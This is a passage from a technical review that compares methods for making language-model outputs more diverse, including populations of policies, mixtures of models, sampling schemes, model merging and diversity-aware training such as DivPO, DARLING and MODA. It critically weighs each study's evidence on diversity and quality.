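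The one-point loss in accuracy may be partly due to chance, since the paper describes only one population of each kind per base model. Granite's repelled members scored higher than the independent ones on MATH-500 (79.3% against 77.6%) but lower on the harder OlympiadBench (47.5% against 50.6%).

RePPO's language-model experiment has every control except human ratings, but it compares one population with another. The researchers never drew 40 solutions from a single trained member, so the results cannot show that five members beat one. They also didn't test training one policy and varying its style instructions, which would take less compute. Style instructions lowered the base models' accuracy, but a trained policy might follow them better.

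Repulsion did find better strategies in one of four Atari games, where the features described how a policy plays. In that game, Seaquest, the features were the player's horizontal position and depth. Independent runs all stayed near the sea floor, and the best of eight policies averaged 1,907 points over five repetitions. Repulsion pushed some policies towards the surface, and the best of eight averaged 3,382. A comparable test for maths would need features that describe the solution method, which are much harder for a program to measure than lists or code blocks.

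### An evolved archive

In *EvoPref*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) evolved adapters for Mistral-7B-Instruct instead of training them by gradient descent. In each of 50 generations, a program scored 32 adapters for helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty and favoured those with the best trade-offs. It made new adapters by adding random changes to existing ones, and sometimes by blending two. An archive divided the range of possible scores into 1,000 cells and kept the best adapter found in each, ending with 187 adapters on average.

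The main comparison is with ORPO, a form of preference optimisation that needs no reference model. EvoPref's "preference coverage" was 82.5%, against 70.0% for ORPO. Its Self-BLEU was lower (0.297 against 0.389), and its answers followed nearly the same template on 11.0% of prompts, against 20.6% for ORPO. Accuracy on RewardBench, a test of preference judgements, was about the same, at 75.5% and 75.0%.

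Guo and colleagues define coverage as the share of 50 groups of prompts on which accuracy exceeds 60%, so it measures how broadly a system does well rather than the diversity of its outputs. The published values don't fit this definition. With 50 groups, the coverage of one run must be a multiple of 2%, and the median of 30 runs must be a multiple of 1%, so neither 82.5% nor the 67.1% reported for DPO is possible.

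A more serious problem is that the paper gives the archive of 187 adapters a single score on every benchmark and never explains how the researchers combined the adapters' results. It defines only a separate entry, "EvoPref-Best", one adapter chosen for safety. The researchers could have averaged the adapters' scores, drawn an adapter at random for each prompt, or counted a group of prompts as covered if any adapter passed.

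Counting a pass by any policy would greatly inflate coverage. On 20 questions with two options each, a policy that guesses gets more than 60% right 13% of the time. Among 187 policies guessing independently, at least one would almost certainly pass. The inflation would be smaller for an archive because its adapters are related, but a single ORPO model would not benefit from it at all.

Each method had the same training budget of 48 GPU-hours. The study has no control population of ORPO runs with different seeds, although the researchers ran ORPO with 30 seeds and could have pooled some of the results. The nearest substitute is a pair of tests that each removed one part of EvoPref. Coverage fell to 71.2% without the archive and to 70.0% without the rule that favours adapters with unusual scores. With either part removed, the evolved population had almost no more coverage than ORPO.

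EvoPref's selection and testing also overlapped. The same safety classifier, Llama Guard, scored harmlessness during evolution and safety in the final test. The honesty score used for selection was based on 100 of the 817 TruthfulQA questions in the final test. On 500 real user requests outside the training data, EvoPref still had higher coverage than ORPO (79.8% vs. 67.1%), but that result depends on the same undefined method of combining adapters.

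Guo and colleagues support their results with a formula for the coverage an archive should reach:

expected coverage = 1 − exp(−(adapters × generations) / (cells × cells per type of preference))

EvoPref states that its formula predicts about 80%, close to the observed result. With the paper's own values of 32 adapters, 50 generations, 1,000 cells and about 4 cells per type, the formula gives 1 − exp(−0.4), or 33%. The paper also reports no human ratings, and says that collecting them would have strengthened its claims. EvoPref is therefore weak evidence that a population beats a single policy.

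### Small portfolios for different preferences

A population can also serve users who want different things. Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2026), in *Many Preferences, Few Policies*, start with several reward functions, such as helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. They describe a user's preference as a set of weights w, and the value of a policy to that user as

J_w(π) = Σ wᵢ · (average reward i) − penalty for departing from the reference model

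The PALM algorithm searches for a small portfolio of policies that includes, for every possible weighting w, at least one policy close to the best achievable. It lays a grid over the possible weights and optimises a new policy only where it cannot prove that an existing one is good enough. It then removes redundant policies.

| Task | Number of rewards | Points in the grid | Policies optimised | Largest portfolio |
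|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLVR-GSM (maths) | 2 | 13 | 6–13 | 3 |
| Safety Alignment | 2 | 25 | 8 | 4 |
| Helpful Assistants | 3 | 61 | 14 | 6 |
| HelpSteer | 4 | 14,911 | 11–12 | 5 |

For the Safety Alignment and Helpful Assistants tasks, optimising a policy meant choosing settings for a method that combines existing models during text generation, so it needed no new training. The other two tasks required a separate fine-tuning run for each policy.

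Kim and colleagues compared PALM with portfolios of the same size built from evenly spaced or random weights, testing all of them on weights not used to build the portfolios. PALM's worst shortfall in value was generally smaller, with a few exceptions for small portfolios. However, PALM optimised at least twice as many policies as it kept, while the other methods optimised only the ones they kept. In a closer comparison, the researchers applied PALM's search and pruning to an evenly spaced grid, with a similar number of policies on average. PALM's own grid still generally did better.

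Evenly spaced weights can produce a portfolio with nearly redundant policies. For the question "Is it wrong to kill rabbits for fun?", the policy with equal weights on two rewards gave almost the same answer as the policy with all the weight on the second reward. PALM chose weights of 0.70 and 0.30 instead, and the resulting policy's answer differed from those of both single-reward policies.

PALM gives each user the policy that suits their weights, so it is closer to routing than to a mixture. It measures shortfalls in reward and is not designed to vary the answers that one user receives.

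A single balanced policy may do fairly well for everyone. Suppose one specialist policy scores 1 on the first reward and 0 on the second, another does the reverse, and a balanced policy scores 0.8 on both. For any user, the balanced policy scores at most 0.2 less than the best of the three. A user who weights the rewards equally gets 0.5 from either specialist, which is 0.3 less than from the balanced policy. A second or third policy is worth adding only if it serves some users much better than the first does. PALM's main results compare portfolios of equal size, so they give little information about how much a provider would lose by deploying one policy.

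### How different are models from different developers?

Policies trained with different seeds or adapters start from the same model. A provider could instead mix models from several developers, which might differ more.

Jiang and colleagues found, discouragingly, that different models' answers were 71% to 82% similar in meaning. Some answers also shared wording. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" when asked to describe a collection of iPhone cases, and two Qwen models produced exactly the same motto for a social media page about success. The researchers suggest that developers may share data sources or train on one another's synthetic text, but they could not check this for proprietary models.

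In Schaeffer and colleagues' stricter baseline, even different ideas for the same prompt were about 70% similar, so such high similarity does not prove that the models had the same ideas. Answers from a single model were usually even more similar to each other, with similarity above 80% for 79% of model-prompt combinations, so using several models could still add some diversity.

*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw and colleagues, 2026) reports the averages needed to estimate that gain. The study used 390 prompts in 13 languages and compared 50 answers per prompt from each of 23 open-weight models with answers from about three people per prompt. Average similarity was 0.857 between two answers from the same model, 0.750 between answers from two different models and 0.657 between answers from two different people.

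Subtracting these from 1 gives distances of 0.143, 0.250 and 0.343. By the formula for mixtures, five models with equal shares would have an average distance of

0.143/5 + (4/5) × 0.250 = 0.229

That distance is 60% greater than one model's, and it closes 43% of the gap between one model and different people. Even a very large number of models could not raise the distance above 0.250, which would close just over half the gap.

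These figures probably overstate the mixture's diversity, because some of the difference between models comes from bad answers. In 245 of the 253 pairs of models, the two models' answers were more alike than people's answers were. All eight exceptions involved one of two tiny models, Gemma-3 270M and Qwen3 0.6B, which often wrote incoherent text in languages other than English. Davey and colleagues did not rate the quality of the answers or remove bad ones. Basque was the only language in which people's answers were more alike than those of different models.

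### Shared meaning, different form

Qiu and colleagues compared 18 models from 2024 to 2026 on 279 open-ended prompts, with 30 answers per model to each prompt. They removed irrelevant and incomplete answers and measured distances on 25 features of the text. Their results make it possible to estimate how much a mixture would gain on each feature.

In the table below, the last column gives the share of the distance between one model's usual variation and random pairs of answers that a mixture of five typical models would cover:

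share = 4/5 × (distance between models − distance within one model) / (distance between random pairs − distance within one model)

| Feature | Distance within one model | Distance between models | Distance between random pairs | Share gained by mixing five models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall meaning (embeddings) | 0.101 | 0.176 | 0.895 | 8% |
| Meaning by sentence matching | 0.263 | 0.321 | 0.559 | 16% |
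| Use of lists | 0.072 | 0.161 | 0.368 | 24% |
| Shared phrases (BLEU) | 0.837 | 0.939 | 0.992 | 53% |
| Use of headings | 0.080 | 0.404 | 0.507 | 61% |
| Type of opening | 0.068 | 0.324 | 0.357 | 71% |

The 8% for overall meaning looks worse than it is because the baseline is random pairs of answers, most of which respond to different prompts. Useful answers to one question could not be that far apart. Mixing five models would increase the distance in meaning by 59% relative to one model's own variation, almost the same as in the multilingual data. The gain in form is much larger, so a user would see clearly different openings, headings and phrases, with less variation in content.

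The 90-pair human study showed that form matters to readers, but a user who wants new ideas gains little from a new layout. Varied phrasing and layout could be useful in synthetic training data even if the ideas stay the same.

The trend over time is somewhat more favourable to mixtures. Between 2024 and 2026, repeated answers from one model became more alike on 17 of the 22 features that changed significantly, while different models moved further apart on 14 of 21. In overall meaning, however, models from different developers became more alike.

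### When mixing lowers quality

*Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tests whether the extra variety from using several models improves quality, which distances between models do not show. In a mixture of agents, several models each propose an answer, and another model combines the proposals into one. The paper compares this with Self-MoA, which combines repeated answers from the single best model instead.

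Self-MoA beat the mixed version by 6.6 percentage points on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which a language model judges responses to instructions. It also scored 3.8% higher on average across tests of knowledge, code reasoning and maths. Li and colleagues explain that mixing different models often lowers the average quality of the proposals, and that the final answer depends heavily on that quality.

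The study compares a population with the right baseline, the best single policy sampled several times. But both systems give the user one combined answer, so the study does not test whether a mixture makes the answers users receive more varied. Its results apply most directly to tasks where one good answer is enough. They also confirm that adding weaker models lowers quality in practice, even when another model can pick out the best parts of the answers.

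### A mixture that people write with

The best evidence for mixtures comes from the November 2026 co-creation study by Nguyen and colleagues. They collected 2,200 scientific hypotheses and 2,200 very short stories. Some came from people working alone, and others from people working with an AI assistant in one of four ways. The researchers used answers straight from the assistant to represent a fifth way, in which people copy its answer. The assistant was either one model, Qwen3-235B, or a mixture of five models from different developers. The mixture also received a persona for each request, such as a crime-novel enthusiast in Washington.

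For each way of working, the researchers split the gain in diversity into the gain from adding personas to Qwen3 and the further gain from using all five models with personas. The table gives both gains when everyone uses the assistant, in percentage points, where the diversity of people working alone is 100%.

| How people used the assistant | Hypotheses: adding personas | Hypotheses: adding models | Stories: adding personas | Stories: adding models |
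|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied its answer (simulated) | +23.8 | +20.0 | +31.1 | +15.1 |
| Wrote a draft for it to finish | +1.8 | +12.0 | +7.2 | +11.2 |
| Finished its draft | +7.6 | −3.2 | +8.8 | +4.8 |
| Gave it ideas to write up | +5.5 | +7.7 | +7.2 | +11.2 |
| Wrote up its ideas | +0.4 | −2.4 | +0.6 | +7.0 |

The mixture helped most when the assistant's answer was left unedited. But in that case personas produced 54% of the gain for hypotheses and 67% for stories, and a provider can add personas to a single model. These shares also depend on the order in which personas and models were added. The researchers did not test five models without personas, so the table does not show what the models would have added alone.

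These estimates are also fairly rough. Qwen3 with personas supplied only about ten answers per task, if each model wrote a fifth of the mixture's answers. The researchers cut the other groups down to the same size. For stories, the figures for finishing a person's draft and for writing up a person's ideas are identical to three decimal places, which may be a copying error.

In a separate test, three people grouped answers to two of the hypothesis tasks by idea, without knowing how the answers were produced. Each set had 20 answers, and the copied ones again came directly from the assistant.

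| Source of the answers | Average number of different ideas |
|---|---|
| People working alone | 7.50 |
| One model, copied | 1.83 |
| Mixture, copied | 7.17 |
| People writing up ideas from one model | 7.67 |
| People writing up ideas from the mixture | 8.50 |

The mixture therefore restored nearly all the variety in ideas that copying from one model removed. But the comparison changed more than the number of models, since the single model was GPT-5.4 without personas and the mixture consisted of ten other models with personas. A mixture is also unnecessary if people write the final text, because answers people wrote themselves using ideas from one model were as varied as answers written without AI.

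The evidence is weakest on quality, although people rated every answer in the main study. Raters judged whether an answer was usable and scored its creativity from 1 to 3, and the quality score is the product of the two. Most answers had only one rater. The paper plots the mixture's ratings without reporting the numbers, and concludes only that the trade-off depends on the task, how people use the assistant and how many of them use it. It is therefore unclear how much quality, if any, a provider would lose by replacing the single model with the mixture.

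### Which populations gain

| Population | What became more varied | Known cost | Most important missing evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, different seeds | Almost nothing in the measured style | One training run per member | Equal number of answers from one trained member |
| Repelled adapters | Style and layout of maths solutions | About one point of accuracy and five training runs | Human ratings, and one trained policy with style instructions |
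| EvoPref's archive | Wording | No loss on automatic benchmarks | How the archive's adapters produced one score |
| PALM's portfolios | The trade-offs between rewards on offer | 6 to 14 policies optimised to keep 3 to 6 | Differences between answers, and human ratings |
| Models from different developers | Form strongly, meaning moderately | Lower average quality when some are weaker | Quality and diversity in the same test |
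| Several models with personas | Ideas across a group of users | Several models to run, unclear effect on quality | The same models without personas |

The case for a mixture of models is strongest when many people will use an assistant's answers with little editing and the group needs different ideas. Personas on a single model are worth trying first, because they supplied more than half of the gain in that situation and need no extra models. Any models the provider adds should come from different developers and be close in quality to the best one. Models that differ only in their random seed are unlikely to be enough.

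On problems with checkable answers, RePPO's five adapters, deliberately trained to differ from one another, did not solve measurably more problems in 40 attempts than five ordinary training runs did. Neither population was compared with 40 attempts by its best member alone.

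## Changing training or sampling to keep more diversity at the same quality

A provider that deploys a single policy can still get more varied answers from it. Someone who can only prompt the model can reword the request, whoever runs it can also change how it samples, and a developer can change the weights or the training. As with a mixture of policies, any such change has to give more diversity than raising the temperature does at the same quality.

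### Changing only the prompt

Verbalized Sampling asks the model for several responses at once, with a probability for each. In the prompt that Zhang and colleagues published, a system message requests five responses, sampled either from the model's full distribution or from the tails, where each response has a probability below 0.10. The user's request, such as a short story about a bear, stays the same. Lowering the probability limit makes the responses more varied, so a user can adjust diversity without access to the sampling settings.

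The method comes from the researchers' theory of typicality bias. A collapsed model answers a request for one joke with the most typical joke, but when asked for a distribution of jokes, its most typical answer is a range of jokes that may resemble what the base model learned.

Zhang and colleagues tested poems, stories and jokes, with 100 prompts for each. They generated 30 responses per prompt, five per call. Mean embedding distance was 1.6 to 2.1 times as high as with direct prompting, which requests one response per call. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 1.5 to 2 times as much as their smaller versions.

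That comparison favours Verbalized Sampling, because its five responses share a context. Asking for five responses without probabilities is a better baseline. In the human study, people rated pairs of responses from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar). The last column of the table shows how much of the gain came from just asking for five responses.

| Task | One response per call | Five responses | Five responses with probabilities | Share of the gain from asking for five |
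|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 | 35% |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 | 6% |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 | 93% |

The paper also reports that the method improved human evaluation scores by 25.7%. This figure matches the increase for poems alone, and it measures diversity, not quality.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the only judge of quality in the creative tasks. The standard Verbalized Sampling prompt lowered quality scores somewhat, though less for larger models. Two longer versions, one with a reasoning step and one spread over several turns, raised the larger models' scores. In tests on poems at temperatures from 0.4 to 1.4, Verbalized Sampling had a better trade-off curve than either baseline on both models tested.

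In a separate test that does not depend on any diversity score, each prompt was used to generate 1,000 maths problems. Small models were fine-tuned on each set and tested on three maths benchmarks. Their average accuracy was 30.6% with problems from direct prompting, 34.3% with plain lists and 36.1% with Verbalized Sampling.

An outside test of Verbalized Sampling was less favourable. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* used simple questions with many valid answers and allowed up to 100 answers. GPT-4o reached 92.8% coverage when the user's message plainly asked for all the answers, but only 77.6% with the original Verbalized Sampling prompt. Most of that gap came from where the instruction was placed, because the plain request reached only 76.3% in the system message. A plain request for a list in the user's message is therefore worth trying first.

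Both kinds of list suit a user who wants several ideas. But if a thousand users each want one story, the provider has to generate five stories for each user and pick one at random, which takes about five times as much compute.

String Seed of Thought instead has the model write a random string and use it as a source of randomness. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) tested this method on Qwen3-8B with the prompt "Name a shade of blue". With the method, 100 answers contained 16 different shades, compared with 18 from ordinary sampling. On open-ended prompts, the method raised mean embedding distance from 0.136 to 0.178.

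### Why temperature and cutoffs recover so little

GPT-5.5 repeatedly answers "Valparaíso, Chile" when asked for a random city. *Sampling More, Getting Less* (Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives this example and studies 14 models to find out why changing the sampling settings does not fix this kind of repetition.

One cause is the shape of the distribution. A typical next-token distribution puts most of its probability on a few tokens and spreads the rest over a long tail. Suppose one valid token has a probability of 90%, four other valid tokens have 1% each, and 6,000 invalid tokens share the remaining 6% equally.

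| Temperature | Favourite token | Other four valid tokens | Invalid tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 4% | 6% |
| 1.3 | 49% | 6% | 45% |
| 2 | 5% | 2% | 93% |

Raising the temperature takes probability from the favourite, but the invalid tokens receive nearly all of it because there are so many of them.

A cutoff that keeps only the five most likely tokens would fix this example, provided the valid tokens rank first. To check whether they do, Banayeeanzade and colleagues had the model complete the text from different possible next tokens and had a model judge decide whether each result was valid. Valid and invalid tokens were mixed far down the ranking. Any cutoff therefore has to drop valid tokens or admit invalid ones, and the problem got worse over the first three tokens. Larger models ranked the tokens only slightly better.

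These losses multiply, so if a cutoff keeps 80% of the valid continuations at each of ten steps, the model can still produce only 11% of the valid responses.

The researchers then built a filter that used the judge's labels to keep only valid tokens, and applied it to just the first two tokens of each response. They compared it with standard cutoffs, using the settings that gave the most diversity with at least 80% validity, so this test did set a minimum for quality. Mean embedding distance was 0.40 with the filter, 0.33 with top-k (which keeps a fixed number of tokens), 0.29 with min-p (which drops tokens far less likely than the most likely one), and 0.25 with either top-p or no cutoff. The reported spread around these averages was 0.11 to 0.15, so the filter's lead over top-k is less certain than its lead over top-p.

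Cutoffs can also fail when the model ranks tokens correctly. When asked to name a US state, Llama 3.1 8B ranked the valid tokens above the invalid ones. A cutoff set to the number of valid tokens at each step achieved perfect validity and diversity, but the standard rules did not, because none of them can detect where the valid tokens end.

### An improvement "without a trade-off"

Another approach coordinates the draws without changing any probabilities. In arithmetic sampling, each possible response gets an arc of a circle proportional to its probability. Independent sampling picks K points at random, so two may easily land on the same response. Arithmetic sampling picks one point at random and spaces the others evenly around the circle.

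Sato (2026), in *Improving the Diversity of LLM Outputs without a Trade-off*, adds DAST, a method that orders the tokens so that those with similar meanings are next to each other. In the usual order, "christmas" and "Christmas" are far apart, so two evenly spaced points can land on both. Computing the new order takes up to four minutes per model, and sampling then takes about two microseconds longer per token.

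The claim of no trade-off is correct in the sense that each response, considered alone, has the same distribution as before, so average quality cannot fall. But this also limits the gain in diversity. An answer with probability p appears Kp times on average in K responses, so its chance of appearing at least once cannot exceed Kp. For an answer with probability 2% and ten responses, the limit is 20%, and independent sampling already reaches 18%.

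The table shows the average number of different good answers that arithmetic sampling produces in the eight-answer example from the start of the report. Each answer counts as a single token.

| Policy | Responses | Independent sampling | Evenly spaced sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on one good answer | 3 | 1.18 | 1.18 |
| 90% on one good answer | 10 | 1.55 | 1.60 |
| Even over four good answers | 3 | 2.24 | 2.88 |
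| Even over four good answers | 10 | 3.74 | 4.00 |

The method helps a policy that is already varied and does almost nothing for a collapsed one.

Sato tested four models of up to 7 billion parameters on ProtoQA, a benchmark of questions such as what people do before leaving for work. The score measures how many of the common human answers a model's set of answers covers. With three answers per question, arithmetic sampling and DAST both scored about 2 to 4 percentage points higher than independent sampling. DAST's new token order added at most 0.33 points over arithmetic sampling.

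ProtoQA answers are only a few words long, so the test does not show whether the method would help with stories. Once two responses differ at an early token, the even spacing no longer coordinates the rest of their text. If the first difference is a character's name, both stories can still have the same plot.

### Combining the model's versions from before and after alignment

A developer with the weights of both the base model and the aligned model can combine them into a new model without further training. *Controlling the Diversity-Quality Trade-Off of LLMs by Merging Models*, from October 2026, takes the lower layers from the aligned model and the upper layers from the base model. Moving the split point changes the balance between diversity and quality, and the merged model takes no more compute to run than either original.

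The researchers merged 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Qwen 2.5 at every possible split. They compared the merged models with both originals at temperatures from 0 to 2, using ten outputs for each of 500 inputs. The table gives the hypervolume for quality and semantic diversity, in thousandths.

| Model and task | Merged | Base model, all temperatures | Aligned model, all temperatures |
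|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, translation | 17.6 | 7.1 | 7.7 |
| Llama 2, summaries | 10.3 | 2.8 | 3.3 |
| Qwen 2.5, translation | 11.5 | 12.0 | 0 |
| Qwen 2.5, summaries | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0 |

Merging clearly beat changing the temperature for Llama 2. For Qwen 2.5, it did better than sampling from the base model on diversity of wording, but not on diversity of meaning. The zeros for the aligned Qwen model arose partly because every model received plain-text prompts. Without its chat template, the aligned model produced worse translations and summaries than its base model.

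The model-merging experiments measured quality only for translation and summaries, where varied content is least useful. For stories, they measured only diversity. Some merged Qwen models wrote stories that varied more in meaning than the base model's, but without quality ratings, the extra variety could come from new ideas or from broken text. A merged model may also lose some of the safety behaviour that the aligned model learned.

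Base-aligned collaboration switches between a base model and an aligned model while generating a single response. Sato describes this as using the more diverse base model where appropriate, and Springer and colleagues note that it trades diversity against instruction following. For example, the base model could choose where a story takes place and the aligned model could write the rest. Deciding when to switch is difficult because token probabilities do not distinguish a choice of plot from a choice of synonym. The provider also has to keep both models in memory.

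### DivPO: preferring rare good answers

Diverse Preference Optimization (DivPO), by Lanchantin and colleagues, uses the ordinary DPO loss but chooses the training pairs differently. For each prompt, the developer takes these steps:

1. Sample a pool of responses from the model and score each with a reward model.
2. Put responses close to the highest reward in one group and responses close to the lowest in another. A setting called ρ gives the width of each group as a percentage of the range between the two.
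3. Take the rarest response in the high group as the preferred answer and the most common response in the low group as the rejected one.
4. Train on this pair as in DPO.

If the model produces five story ideas and ρ is 30%, the high group starts at 0.17 and the low group ends at 0.13.

| Story idea | Reward | How common | Role in DPO | Role in DivPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost dog | 0.20 | Common | Preferred | |
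| Lighthouse keeper | 0.18 | Rare | | Preferred |
| Dragon | 0.15 | Common | | |
| Lost dog, badly told | 0.12 | Common | | Rejected |
| Nonsense | 0.10 | Rare | Rejected | |

Rarity was defined either by how unlikely a response is under the model or by how infrequent its words are. Another method was to ask a language model to choose.

"Diverse Preference Optimization" reports results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the persona task, where the original model often named people Astrid. Diversity was measured as the number of different names, cities and jobs as a share of valid outputs. It averaged 24.1% for the original model, 8.5% after online DPO, which trains on new responses generated as the model learns, and 54.1% after online DivPO. The advertised gain of 45.6% is the difference between DivPO and DPO in percentage points. DivPO's diversity was more than six times DPO's, while their reward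 scores were about the same, at 0.141 and 0.139.

Training favoured rare words and the evaluation counted distinct words, so the method was scored on something close to the measure it optimised. The task also did not test the quality groups, because every persona in the right format received the same reward.

The paper's other headline figure, a 74.6% increase in story diversity, is for lists of five story keywords, not full stories. Quality was also 6.4% lower than with DPO. At the same reward, though, DivPO matched or beat the diversity of every baseline, including the original model at several temperatures and DPO with several values of β.

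The gain was much smaller when the original model turned these keywords into paragraph-long stories. With ρ at 30%, 16 stories contained 15% more distinct words than with DPO, and their reward was 2.3% lower. With ρ at 10%, they contained 4% more, and their reward was 0.8% lower. Neither test included human ratings.

### Rewards for being different

DARLING, which Li and colleagues introduced in 2025, puts diversity into the reward for reinforcement learning by multiplying a response's quality by its diversity. An odd response with a quality of 0.1 and a diversity of 1.0 therefore earns a reward of 0.10, less than the 0.16 for a good response that scores 0.8 and 0.2. Adding the scores would instead give the odd response the higher reward, 1.1 to 1.0.

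QEMPO, the method Pan and colleagues propose, maximises the entropy of the output while requiring a minimum quality. If the only requirement is an average reward of at least q, the solution has the form

π(y) ∝ exp(λ · r(y))

where λ is just large enough to reach q. This is the RLHF target without the reference model, so equally good answers become equally likely. In the earlier example with good answers at 40% and 10%, RLHF keeps their ratio at 80 to 20. With wrong answers treated as one response and a required quality of 0.99, entropy maximisation gives each good answer 49.5%.

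Giving equally good texts equal probability can still make some ideas much more likely than others. If a model can write one plot in 1,000 ways and another in ten, all equally good, the first plot gets 99% of the probability. Dropping the reference model also makes any nonsense that the reward model overrates as likely as a good answer.

*Forty Shades of Blue* presents MODA, which trains one model to answer in several modes. The system prompt gives the model a role number from 1 to 6, with no description of the role. Each response gets a diversity reward based on its embedding distance from the nearest of the other five responses, but only if its quality passes a threshold. Users who want a single ordinary answer leave out the role.

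The threshold for each prompt comes from five answers by the original model:

threshold = lowest score + α · (highest score − average score)

For scores of 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8 with α = 0.5, the threshold is 3.5. The model can therefore earn the diversity reward for an answer that scores below the original model's average of 5.

The paper compares MODA with DARLING and DivPO on Qwen3-8B. The task in PreScience is to write the title and abstract of a future paper based on earlier work.

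| System | Embedding distance, INFINITY-CHAT | Distance and quality, NoveltyBench | Distance and quality, PreScience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.132 | 0.224 and 4.58 | 0.155 and 4.25 |
| DARLING, MODA's training data | 0.203 | 0.281 and 5.24 | 0.541 and 2.33 |
| DARLING, its own recipe | 0.185 | 0.335 and 4.00 | 0.192 and 4.03 |
| DivPO | 0.274 | 0.380 and 4.87 | 0.233 and 3.96 |
| MODA | 0.482 | 0.470 and 5.47 | 0.176 and 3.96 |
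| Original model, reasoning on | 0.136 | 0.258 and 4.90 | 0.136 and 3.79 |
| MODA, reasoning on | 0.909 | 0.800 and 3.39 | 0.194 and 3.68 |

Without reasoning, MODA improved both diversity and quality on NoveltyBench. But training rewarded embedding distance, and the evaluation also measured it. On INFINITY-CHAT, the score from a separate classifier of whether two answers differ rose much less than embedding distance, from 0.400 to 0.472, although the two scales are not directly comparable.

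With reasoning on, the increase in distance looks like a failure, because MODA's answers to the same prompt were probably drifting off the subject. A distance of 0.909 corresponds to an average similarity of about 0.09, slightly below Jiang and colleagues' figure for randomly paired answers, though the embedding models may differ. NoveltyBench quality also fell, from 4.90 to 3.39.

The paper claims that MODA beats every baseline on both quality and diversity on INFINITY-CHAT. But the quality figure in that comparison is accuracy on seven general benchmarks, which the model answered without a role, so it does not measure the quality of the diverse answers. Average accuracy without reasoning rose from 62.9% to 73.2%, with about five sixths of the gain coming from two multiple-choice tests, HellaSwag and TruthfulQA.

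Embedding distance can miss similarities between answers, as one of the paper's examples shows. When asked for a well-received book, the original model named *To Kill a Mockingbird* six times. MODA's six roles named six different books, but these included four with similar titles: *The Night Fire*, *The Night Circus*, *The Night Tiger* and *The Midnight Library*.

### Annotations and model size

Springer and colleagues try to preserve the variety that a base model has learned. They insert short tags before each passage of pretraining text to give details such as its topic, location and characters, so the base model learns to predict a wide range of tags. During supervised fine-tuning, the model sees the tags for each example response but trains only on the response. When it answers a prompt, it first writes tags and then a response that follows them.

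Their reason for changing pretraining is that larger base models wrote more varied stories, but larger instruction-tuned models wrote less varied ones. *NoveltyBench* had reported this trend first. The researchers tested Qwen2.5 models (0.5 to 72 billion parameters) and Llama 3 models (1 to 70 billion). A language model labelled each story's genre, location, main character and five other attributes, and the diversity score was the average entropy of the labels. The trend persisted when they asked the models to brainstorm ideas before writing, but asking for several stories in one context kept diversity roughly constant across the Llama sizes.

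The researchers suggest that larger models fit the narrow fine-tuning data more closely. In their training runs, models wrote less varied stories when they fitted these data better or trained on more examples. The researchers also fine-tuned a model on sets of about 200,000 short stories with 5, 14 or 48 topics. After ordinary fine-tuning, more varied training sets produced more varied stories. This is stronger evidence that narrow data cause narrow output than the Olmo 3 comparison, which did not isolate the effect of the data.

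The next table gives the story diversity scores for models the researchers trained from scratch.

| Parameters | Base model | Ordinary fine-tuning | With annotations | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 8.24 | 6.86 | 7.87 | 73% |
| 1 billion | 8.47 | 6.64 | 7.67 | 56% |
| 2.5 billion | 8.56 | 6.88 | 8.30 | 85% |

Diversity after ordinary fine-tuning does not fall as models get larger in this table, so the evidence for the size effect in stories comes from the public models. Their developers may not have trained every size in the same way.

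The method barely changed general ability at 2.5 billion parameters, where average accuracy on nine benchmarks was 62.3% with annotations and 62.4% without. Annotated models also wrote more diverse stories at the same judged quality across temperatures from 0.6 to 1.1. But the same model, Qwen3-30B, wrote the tags, labelled the stories for the diversity score and judged their quality. The tags and labels both covered details such as location, so the score measures something close to what the method was designed to preserve. Embedding distance, a more independent measure, also improved on most of the other prompt sets.

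The main obstacle is the expense of annotating the pretraining data and training a new base model. Adding tags only during fine-tuning would avoid this, but the 1-billion-parameter model then scored 7.06, well below the 7.67 of the full method.

### Comparing the options

| Method | Access needed | Cost | What becomes more varied | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalized Sampling | Prompt | Several responses per call | Meaning | Moderate: people confirmed the diversity, but a model judged quality and an outside test found little advantage over plain lists |
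| Temperature and cutoffs | Sampling settings | None | Wording more than meaning | Strong evidence that the gain is limited |
| Arithmetic sampling with DAST | Sampling code | Up to four minutes of setup | Short answers | Exact guarantee that average quality stays the same; small gains on one dataset |
| Merging layers | Weights of both versions | No training | Wording and, for Llama 2, meaning | Moderate for translation and summaries; weak for stories |
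| Base-aligned collaboration | Both models during generation | Two models in memory | Depends on when the base model takes over | Plausible mechanism |
| DivPO | Preference training | Many sampled responses per prompt | Names and word choice | Good on short outputs at equal reward; small gains in full stories |
| DARLING | Reinforcement learning | A diversity score for every response | Meaning | Mixed in a rival method's tests |
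| QEMPO | Preference training | A new training run | Texts with equal reward | Sound theory, but it does not guarantee more ideas |
| MODA | Reinforcement learning | Six responses per prompt in training | Embedding distance | Promising without reasoning; quality fell on NoveltyBench with reasoning |
| Annotations | Pretraining and fine-tuning | A new base model | Story content | Good controls, but only small models and one model as annotator and judge |
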